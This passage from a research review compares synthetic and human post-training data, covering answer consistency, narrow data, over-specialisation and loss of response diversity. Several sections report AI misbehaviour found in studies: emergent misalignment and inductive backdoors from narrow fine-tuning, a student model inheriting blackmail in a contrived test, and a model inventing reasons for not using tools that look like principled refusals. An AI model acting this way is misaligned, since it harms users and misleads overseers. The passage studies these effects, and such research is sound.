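One advantage of model-written answers is their consistency. Suppose ten annotators each open their answers in a different way, equally often, and nothing in the prompt reveals who wrote which answer. Even a perfectly trained student has a loss of at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3, at the token where the formats diverge. With 1,000 examples, it sees each format about 100 times. If a single generator always uses one format, the student sees that format in all 1,000 examples, and the loss at that token can fall to zero. The student learns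 faster because the answers vary less, but this is also why advocates of human data worry that the model's outputs will become less diverse.

Some developers seek this consistency. *MedPsy* (2026) generated about 10 million rows of synthetic data for its medical models and used one teacher, Baichuan-M3-235B, to write every long answer used in SFT, rather than taking answers from open datasets, which would have come from a mixture of models.

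Model-written answers also tend to be closer to what the student would have written. To see why this matters, take the raw score $z_y$ that the student gives the correct next token before converting scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \pi_y)}{\partial z_y} = \pi_y - 1$$

where $\pi_y$ is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 produces a gradient of size 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 produces a gradient of size 0.9. If a human solution is correct but phrased in a way the student finds unlikely, much of the training goes into changing the student's phrasing. If the phrasing is already familiar, the large gradients fall mostly on the steps the student would have got wrong.

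Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this idea on two models that are now outdated, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned the models on up to 1,000 questions per dataset in mathematics, programming and common-sense reasoning. The questions stayed the same, while the answers came from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Model-written answers usually worked better, with the largest gains in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. Llama 2's programming scores differed by a point or two.

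The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 writes out more of its reasoning. Ren and colleagues checked this by asking for still more detail. Mistral's results on algebra problems were as follows:

| Training answers | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 162 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4, answering freely | about 330 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, told to go step by step | 452 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, expanding the human solutions | 484 | 22.3% |

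Additional detail alone can't explain this pattern, since the longest answers gave little of the benefit. Ren and colleagues then had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity, measured on the student before fine-tuning. Mistral reached 30.3% on algebra with the more familiar versions (average perplexity 2.1) and 23.1% with the less familiar ones (4.7). But the scores for the familiar versions are nearly identical to those for GPT-4's original answers, so the test may mostly have compared originals with paraphrases, and paraphrasing could have made the reasoning clumsier.

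In a more persuasive experiment, they had the student answer each question itself and GPT-4 correct the mistakes with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own and presumably no better reasoned. Even so, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra after training on them, compared with 30.2% after training on GPT-4's answers, and 40.9% compared with 36.5% on the programming test HumanEval. On GSM8K it scored 56.2% with the corrected answers, slightly lower than with GPT-4's.

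Training answers that resemble a model's own output still have to be correct. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers to ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with human explanations, keeping only answers with the correct final choice. It scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on the human explanations. Many of the retained answers had reached the right choice through bad reasoning, because the filter checked only the final choice. A developer who relies on a model's own output therefore needs to check more than the final answer.

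### Closeness to the student in agent training

The same issue arises when models learn to act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with software tools. Demonstrations from an expert model show only the situations the expert gets into. A weaker student soon makes a mistake the expert never made, and its training data doesn't show what to do next.

In *JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the student model proposes an action at each step, and a judge, typically the expert model itself, decides whether the action is sensible. If it is, the student continues. If not, the expert supplies a replacement. The method also carries out some of the rejected actions and records how the expert would recover. The training data pairs every situation with the expert's action as the target, and training can give less weight to steps the student already handled well.

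On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, a 9-billion-parameter student trained this way completed 28.5% of tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 17.8% after training on expert demonstrations alone. On AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks in phone apps, a 2-billion-parameter student reached 40.9% instead of 32.1%. The 9-billion-parameter student already did well on AppWorld and gained only about one point.

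Training on the student's own successful attempts, without help from the expert, was a poor substitute and scored 7.6% on AutomationBench. The student rarely succeeded, so it learned only from tasks it could already do. Data that resembles the student's own output helps only if it also contains something new to the student.

Without the recovery examples, the smaller student's AppWorld score fell to 33.4%, barely above the 32.1% from expert demonstrations. Most of the benefit for this student therefore came from seeing its own mistakes corrected, which is different from the familiar phrasing that Ren and colleagues studied.

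All the training actions in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments came from models, so the results do not compare human with synthetic data, but they do suggest a practical reason to rely on synthetic data. This kind of training set has to be made anew for each student model, with an expert available at every step. A model can supervise every step of thousands of attempts, but paying people to do the same for each new student would be very expensive.

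### What open recipes contain

Developers who publish their post-training data have largely moved to model-written answers. Their reports list the sources of the prompts but don't identify the writer of every answer, so the shares of human-written answers below are estimates. Original answers kept from the OpenAssistant, No Robots, FLAN and Aya datasets are counted as human-written.

| SFT set | Examples | Human-written answers, by examples |
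|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | about 22% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | about 9% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 2,268,468 | close to 0% |

Tülu 3's developers kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise generally had GPT-4o write a new one (*Tulu 3* (2024) lists all the sources). Nearly half of the human share comes from FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks. Many of these tasks call for very short answers, so the human share measured in tokens is probably well below 22%.

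Language models wrote all the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and GPT-4o judged them. The developers also took prompts from existing preference datasets, including the human-rated HelpSteer2, and regenerated both the answers and the judgements. Models trained on the regenerated datasets did better than those trained on the originals. Because the answers and judgements changed together, this doesn't show that GPT-4o judged better than the human annotators.

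Olmo 3, from the same institute, relies even more on synthetic data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think version learned to reason from long worked answers, mostly written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The OpenAssistant and Aya datasets already had human answers, but the developers used only their prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning. The Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT model. Across both rounds of SFT, humans wrote the answers in only about 4% to 5% of its examples.

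*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models whose pre-training alone included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Its developers do not state what share of the post-training data was synthetic, but they publish pipelines that others can use to regenerate the mid- and post-training data, which would hardly be possible if annotators had written most of it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on synthetic data alone. These models follow instructions without separate SFT, while a 600-million-parameter model of the same design trained on web text gave no valid answers until it was post-trained, and still performed worse afterwards. This result is about pre-training, however, and such pipelines often start from human sources such as Wikipedia.

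These recipes show what competent developers choose, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Developers would have reason to choose synthetic data because it is cheaper and faster to produce, even if human data were somewhat better. The recipes also depend on people for many of the prompts. Removing WildChat, a set of real users' prompts with GPT-4's answers, from the Tülu 3 training data lowered the 8B model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 7.5.

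Synthetic answers also eventually stop helping in these recipes, as they did for Banerjee and colleagues. *Olmo 3* reports that training the Think model on further reasoning from Qwen3 32B after SFT made it worse. Pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and using the pairs for preference training, improved the model on many benchmarks. This different use of synthetic data overcame the limit of imitation without adding human-written answers.

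## The case that narrow data does the damage, whoever wrote it

The SFT loss does not depend on who wrote an answer, so researchers who blame narrowness look at the make-up of the whole training set. They argue that a model over-specialises when too many of its training examples share one subject, format or way of responding. A model trained on 10,000 replies that all ask for clarification should ask for it just as readily whether ten annotators or a generator wrote them.

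If narrow data does the damage regardless of who wrote it, a varied synthetic set should do little damage and a narrow human set should do a lot. Adding examples that break the pattern should also repair the damage, even if a model writes them. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data, so the claim about human data rests largely on the proposed mechanism.

### Why the model learns the shorter rule

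If every training request is ambiguous, the shorter rule "always ask" costs a model no more than "ask when the request is ambiguous". The cost rises as the set gains clear requests with direct answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of such examples. A model that can't tell clear requests from ambiguous ones does best by asking with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and its average loss at the point where it decides is

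$$H(\varepsilon) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log\varepsilon$$

A model that can tell them apart can bring this loss to zero, so $H(\varepsilon)$ is the most that training can gain from learning the condition. This maximum is zero when the set has no clear requests, 0.06 when they make up 1% of the examples, 0.20 at 5% and 0.33 at 10%.

That explains why the model need not learn the condition, but not why its behaviour changes on clear requests, which the training set never included. A toy model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let the model's score for asking be

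$$s = b + wc$$

where $c$ is 1 for an ambiguous request and 0 for a clear one, and let the probability of asking be $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Before training, $b=-4$ and $w=0$, so the model asks 1.8% of the time. Since every training request is ambiguous, each update raises $b$ and $w$ by the same amount. When $s$ reaches 4, the model asks in response to 98% of ambiguous requests. By then $b$ has risen to 0, so it also asks in response to half of the clear ones.

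The result is worse if the model detects ambiguity weakly. With $c=0.5$ for ambiguous requests, $b$ rises twice as fast as $w$ and ends at 2.4, and the model responds to 92% of clear requests with a question. Adding clear requests with direct answers to the training data would pull $b$ back down, so that asking would depend on $w$ instead.

Real models also seem more likely to learn the unconditional rule. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A post on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how the researchers got models to give bad advice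 only on medicine by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains. The penalty serves the same purpose as the clear requests in the toy model.

### Sound examples in a misleading set

An answer to someone facing a hard decision may reasonably open with sympathy. If a large part of the fine-tuning set opens this way, the model learns to do it far too often. A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time finds nothing to remove, because each opening is reasonable on its own.

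Factual training data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, but the model's views shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Just 200 dry questions were enough to produce shifts of this kind. The model kept its general capabilities, so a capability benchmark would have missed the change. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. On subjects unrelated to birds, it then behaved as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

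### How a repeated pattern got past Google DeepMind's checks

The Gemini 3 Flash model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" was trained on carefully checked data. Google DeepMind split a list of desired traits into parts and had Gemini 3.1 Pro invent situations in which each trait mattered. Pro responded to each situation with the trait in its instructions, then revised its answer in a separate conversation. The team checked that the situations were realistic, filtered out poor answers and removed prompts that were too similar to others. None of these steps measured how often the answers repeated the same behavior. The team also designed every prompt to call for one of the traits, so the data contained almost no examples to teach the model when to leave a trait out.

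The team then added a check that covers the whole dataset. A model scans several batches of conversations and lists the patterns that recur in each. The pipeline merges these lists into clusters and keeps only patterns that appeared in more than one scan. It then turns each pattern into an automatic rater, which counts matches across a larger sample at a loose and a strict threshold.

This method turned up a possible explanation for a poor result on a safety test. In the test, the model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with delusions who tries to get the therapist to agree with them. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's emotions, which could easily lead to accepting whatever the user believed. When the team removed those examples and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. Its tendency to confirm delusions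 hardly changed, so these openings probably didn't cause the poor result. Removing the examples that opened with a direct verdict made no clear difference to the delusion score either.

In both tests, removing the examples that showed a habit reduced the habit by only a little over a fifth. Milder examples may have remained in the data, and the model may already have had some of the habit.

The synthetic conversations also contained no tool calls, so they never showed when one was needed, and the model sometimes became worse at using tools. The mechanism is the same as with clarification. This also made the safety results harder to interpret, because a model that can't call a tool may invent a reason for not doing so, which looks like a principled refusal.

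Mixing in the ordinary SFT data used for the starting model helped a lot with these problems. Training on synthetic data alone, after ordinary SFT had finished, was much more likely to produce strange behaviour. But the team generally trained its mixtures from a model that had not yet been through SFT, so the improvement could come partly from the timing. The team also had the most success with a traits document that explained when not to follow a trait, but did not test this separately.

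The resulting faults can be fairly shallow. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) uses "over-specialisation" for a model that applies a task's format where it doesn't belong, and notes that the model's deeper knowledge may remain intact. This would fit Google DeepMind's finding that its final models showed no significant loss of capability.

### Tracing faults to parts of the training data

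A dataset can be broad overall and still narrow on one subject. Murray and colleagues call training on such data "chunky" post-training, because developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. The researchers built one tool to find the resulting faults and another to trace them to their source.

The first tool, SURF, starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting correct statements. It picks up to five prompt features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a one-word answer, and a model writes prompts that combine them. A judge model scores how clearly the tested model's answers show the fault. In the next round, SURF picks features from the highest-scoring prompts more often. It needs no access to the tested model's parameters, so it also works on commercial models. In one answer it elicited, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 5+8=13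 incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Haiku's training data is private, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the cause.

For models with public training data, TURF identifies what is wrong with a faulty answer, finds the 1,000 training answers whose descriptions match that fault most closely, and counts which features are most common in their prompts. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches for this fault, 831 had prompts with highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

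A count like this shows only a correlation, but Murray and colleagues also tested whether the training data caused one habit. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as do 93% of the solutions to such problems in its training data. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of the original solutions and copies without the phrase. When no solution contained the phrase, the models never used it. In the mixtures, how often they used it depended on how many solutions included it. The problems and the reasoning came from the same source throughout, so the repeated phrase must have caused the habit.

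Some of Tülu 3's other faults probably come from human writing. The model sometimes claims that Ai2, its developer, made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues trace this to 220 prompts about the model's identity, out of about 940,000 examples. The developers presumably wrote the answers to those prompts by hand. Tülu 3 also gives unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and a plausible source is Aya, the multilingual dataset with human-written answers.

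The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 all learned these habits. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of them and weakened others. Preference data can also contain unwanted patterns. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on two open preference datasets improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

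### Signs of a narrow subject inside the model

Narrow training also changes how a model processes text unrelated to the training subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, including bad advice about baking cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice or to play a word-guessing game.

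The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations, the numbers a layer of the model computes for a token. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, averaged the difference, and translated this average into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on the baking documents, the words included "culinary". When they added a scaled-up version of the average difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about baking cakes.

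An AI agent given these clues identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when allowed five exchanges with each. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the models were lowering their loss by representing the training subject all the time, whatever they were reading. To test this, they took the average difference $\bar\delta$ and removed its effect while the fine-tuned model read a text:

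$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^{2}}$$

$h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$ are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$, so the formula replaces that part with the original model's and leaves the rest unchanged. All three models tested this way did worse on their fine-tuning documents, but the Qwen and Llama models did better on ordinary web text. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing other parts of its activations was also disruptive. In the Qwen and Llama models, the constant shift helps on the training set and hurts performance elsewhere, much like $b$ in the toy model.

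Adding unrelated text reduced the shift. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents on one subject with between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. With one web sample for every ten synthetic documents, the signs of the subject were already much weaker, although 91% of the examples were still synthetic. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. With twice as many web samples as synthetic documents, adding the difference to the activations barely changed the subject of the model's answers. The number of synthetic documents stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from training on fewer of them.

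Adding web text at 1:0.1 removed nearly all signs of the subject from the Llama model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened the signs, but it reduced learning of the false facts too.

Web text differs from the synthetic documents in both breadth and authorship, so this experiment alone can't show which difference helped. Another of their tests makes breadth the more likely explanation. When they mixed model-written conversations from UltraChat into the training data for the harmful-advice models, the signs of the subject again became weaker. They also found no clear signs of this kind from the broad post-training of ordinary chat models, which very likely included a lot of model-written text.

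Although the signs were weaker after the researchers mixed in UltraChat, the models trained on harmful advice remained misaligned. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* notes that studies disagree about whether harmless data prevents such misalignment, and attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts.

### Changing the variety of synthetic data

The most direct way to separate narrowness from authorship is to have one generator produce several datasets that differ in variety. Zhu and colleagues did this with seven versions of a question-answering set and seven of a story-completion set. They varied the stories by giving the generator a longer or shorter list of topics, and the question-answering sets by replacing some of the new questions with paraphrases of others. They measured variety as the share of five-word sequences that were unique.

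In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, more varied synthetic data gave a lower loss on human test data in both tasks. The pattern was less consistent when they changed the size of the question-answering set. GPT-2, the smallest model, got worse as the questions became more varied, perhaps because it already struggled with the long passages. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. When they added synthetic questions to a small human set, the less varied ones helped more. They recommend moderate variety for developers with little human data, if the synthetic data otherwise resembles the human data.

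*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a simpler comparison between two synthetic sets of 5,000 programming problems, one varied and the other with many similar problems. The model trained on the varied set solved 56.7% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, and the model trained on the other set solved 50.0%, a difference of 11 problems. These scores measure the gain on the targeted task, so they show that repetition wastes training examples, but not that it harms other abilities.

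### The objection that generators are narrow by nature

Supporters of human data can accept all of this and still object that generators tend to produce narrow data. Even the most varied synthetic questions in Zhu and colleagues' study covered only a small part of the human questions' range. Banerjee and colleagues' generator kept reusing a few templates despite its random personas. If model-written data is usually narrow, a developer who avoids it also avoids the narrowness, so it matters little in practice which of the two does the damage.

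A further experiment by Google DeepMind strengthens this objection, because it shows that broad prompts alone do not stop a student model from picking up its teacher's faults. The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and changed only the answers. Gemini 3 Flash showed two known Gemini faults when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, confusion about dates in 2026 and blackmail in a contrived test. It showed neither when trained on the original answers. With answers from other models, the student's scores moved toward the teacher's. A third fault, expressing negative emotions, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on the teacher.

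So a generator can pass on its habits across a wide range of subjects. But almost all the answers compared came from models, so the experiment shows that the choice of generator matters and provides little evidence about human writing. A single human author would presumably pass on habits too. Using several generators would dilute each one's habits, and *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) finds that models trained on several sources predict human text better than models trained on one.

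The same experiment suggests a way to remove a habit without human text. Prompts that mentioned dates made up roughly 5% to 10% of the set, and Gemini's answers to them were enough to cause the date confusion. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect, because related behaviour in the remaining answers still produced the confusion. When the team kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the confusion disappeared. This fits the toy model, in which removing examples of asking does not lower $b$, but adding examples of answering directly does. It may also explain why deleting the examples with a repeated opening had so little effect in the earlier experiment.

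Developers can therefore make synthetic data less narrow, but this may not make it as good as human data. Zhu and colleagues' synthetic stories were more varied than the human ones but still gave worse results, which repetition can't explain. To find out how much authorship matters, researchers would need to compare human and synthetic datasets that match in subject, length and repeated patterns.

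## Is response diversity lost to the data or to the training method?

Response diversity is how much a model's answers differ when you give it the same prompt many times. If narrow data reduces it, a broader training set should preserve it. But many researchers used to attribute the loss to the training method, especially training from human feedback. Separating the two effects requires changing the data and the method one at a time.

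### Measuring response diversity

The simplest measures of diversity among a model's $K$ answers to one prompt are based on wording. One counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all the answers and divides by the number expected in random text of the same length. Another, Self-BLEU, measures how much each answer's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a lower score means more variety.

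To compare meanings, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ of length 1, with similar texts close together. Semantic diversity is the mean distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

It is 0 when all the answers are identical and about 1 when they are unrelated.

Researchers also measure contradiction. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average of the first probability minus the second. It is near 0 if the answers all imply each other, near 1 if most neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs implication.

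The Vendi score turns semantic similarity into an effective number of different answers. It uses the matrix of similarities $e_i \cdot e_j$, divided by $K$ so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Take four answers, three of them identical and one unrelated. The matrix is

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

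The three identical answers produce one eigenvalue of 3/4 and two of zero, and the unrelated answer produces one of 1/4. The entropy is $-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25\log 0.25 = 0.562$, so the score is $e^{0.562}$, or about 1.75. The score is below 2, the number of different answers, because one answer appears three times and the other only once.

| Four answers | Semantic diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
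| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

Responses can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. "Try a mushroom risotto" and "How about cooking rice with porcini tonight?" have no words in common but recommend nearly the same dinner. "Try a mushroom curry" recommends a different dish, though it shares most of its words with the first suggestion. A model that always suggested risotto, in new words each time, would score well on a measure of distinct word sequences and badly on semantic diversity.

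### The earlier case against human feedback

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training in which a separate reward model scores the answers. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, which is now very old, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then applied RLHF using 64,000 human comparisons, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

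The summaries were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and meaning, though the contradiction score hardly differed. The RLHF summaries were also better, even on news articles, which the training had not covered. This supported the view that RLHF improves quality but reduces diversity.

But Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base model, so they couldn't tell how much SFT had already removed. In a second experiment, on following instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones. Another possibility is that SFT had left RLHF little variety to remove, because the SFT answers in that experiment all came from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

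There is a good theoretical reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best possible result:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The probability of the higher-reward answer rises to 52% at $\beta = 1$, 73% at $\beta = 10$ and 99% at $\beta = 50$. The target for SFT on equal numbers of the two answers would be 50% each. Reward training can therefore make a slightly preferred answer almost certain, which in theory SFT does not do.

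When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, both quality and diversity fell, even though a stronger penalty would be expected to preserve diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the penalty itself favours majority preferences, and proposes a method that controls diversity separately from closeness to the starting model.

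Preference data can add its own bias. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour answers the base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would still push towards conventional answers, so some of the loss of diversity attributed to RLHF comes from the preference data.

### Following one model family through its training

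Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had a much better view of the separate stages. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each one. The researchers studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

- The base model itself.
- Three checkpoints of Think, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its SFT used reasoning traces from two teachers.
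- Three checkpoints of Instruct, after the same three stages. Its SFT used about as many examples, from more sources and without reasoning traces.
- Six RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

They tested these on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and removed any reasoning before measuring. This table gives changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks:

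| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity during SFT, before any preference training. The Instruct model had more left after SFT, and DPO then removed much of it. The amount of diversity DPO removes therefore varies, and DPO seems to narrow a model mainly when the model is still diverse after SFT.

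Yet the two models ended with almost the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data influences when and how sharply diversity falls, but that raising the final level probably requires changing the training method. A developer who broadens the SFT data and then runs the usual DPO could lose most of the benefit.

Reinforcement learning also affected models differently. It restored a little of Think's diversity but, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, reduced Instruct's by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work that found a steadier decline, in which models asked for a random draw converged further on a single answer at every stage of post-training, even though they could describe the correct distribution.

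Olmo 3 mainly lost diversity of meaning. Its Vendi score, averaged over the tasks, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 samples contained the equivalent of fewer than two distinct answers. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Base models often repeat themselves within a long answer, which could explain their low score for distinct word sequences even when their stories differ in content.

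Sampling settings explain little of this. The base model was run below its recommended temperature of 1.0, but this reduced the diversity of its answers by only about 11%.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's answers converge because it reasons before answering. When they made it skip the reasoning, diversity barely changed on most tasks, so they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their summarisation results fit this conclusion less well. On Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both sets of news articles. However, the summaries got much worse, so some of the added diversity may just reflect their lower quality.

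### Separating removed errors from real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes gives more uniform answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To distinguish this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls equally on both measures, the model's correct answers have become less varied, but if it falls only on the first, the model is just making fewer errors.

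On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Instruct's diversity was 0.222 lower than the base model's over all answers and 0.138 lower over correct answers. About 62% of the loss was therefore real narrowing, and 38% came from removing errors. The same calculation from their published averages gives these results for the final Instruct model:

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Real narrowing |
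|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval to real narrowing, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake, since 38% is the share of the loss that came from removing errors. The other differences don't change the ranking much.

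The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, and the measure only includes problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's figure probably comes from a small and relatively easy group. A separate comparison of program structure still supports the contrast between the two programming tasks. Among correct solutions, the average structural distance on HumanEval was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct. On MBPP it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct.

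The same check shows that RL-Zero's high diversity was not just a by-product of poor accuracy. These models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, but their correct answers were also nearly as varied as the base model's. They kept their diversity largely because this training had changed them much less, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

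### What the Olmo comparison leaves open

Instruct's training started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the diversity. Instruct's training recovered some of it, leaving the 38% loss in the table. This makes the comparison less clean, because nobody knows how much diversity Instruct's data would have preserved if training had started from the base model. The recovery also counts against the idea that SFT always narrows a model, since a second round of SFT on broader data made the answers more varied.

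The two SFT sets differ in much more than the number of generators. The Instruct set has no reasoning traces, includes examples of calling software functions, and covers a different mixture of prompts. Any of these differences could have affected diversity. The DPO sets also differ.

Both sets are largely synthetic, so the comparison also can't show whether human data would have done better. In these results, broad synthetic data did better than narrow, at least until preference training began.

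### Keeping the data fixed and changing the method

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with different loss functions. Their main dataset was Alpaca, a collection of model-generated instructions and answers. With the ordinary SFT loss, models wrote better answers, but the answers overlapped more with each other.

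In theory, SFT should reproduce the variety of its data. But a typical dataset has only one answer to each prompt, and the standard loss keeps falling as the model gives that answer more probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop in diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning set and forgetting alternatives it learned in pre-training.

Their loss, TOFU, addresses both. It gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, which leaves relatively more for the rare ones. It also applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the sharpening squares their probabilities before rescaling them. For the copy to give the correct token 90%, the model itself needs to give it only 75%, because $0.75^2/(0.75^2+0.25^2) = 0.9$. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to push the alternative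 towards zero.

These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, with lower Self-BLEU meaning more varied wording:

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality (0–5) | Short instructions: Self-BLEU | Short instructions: quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
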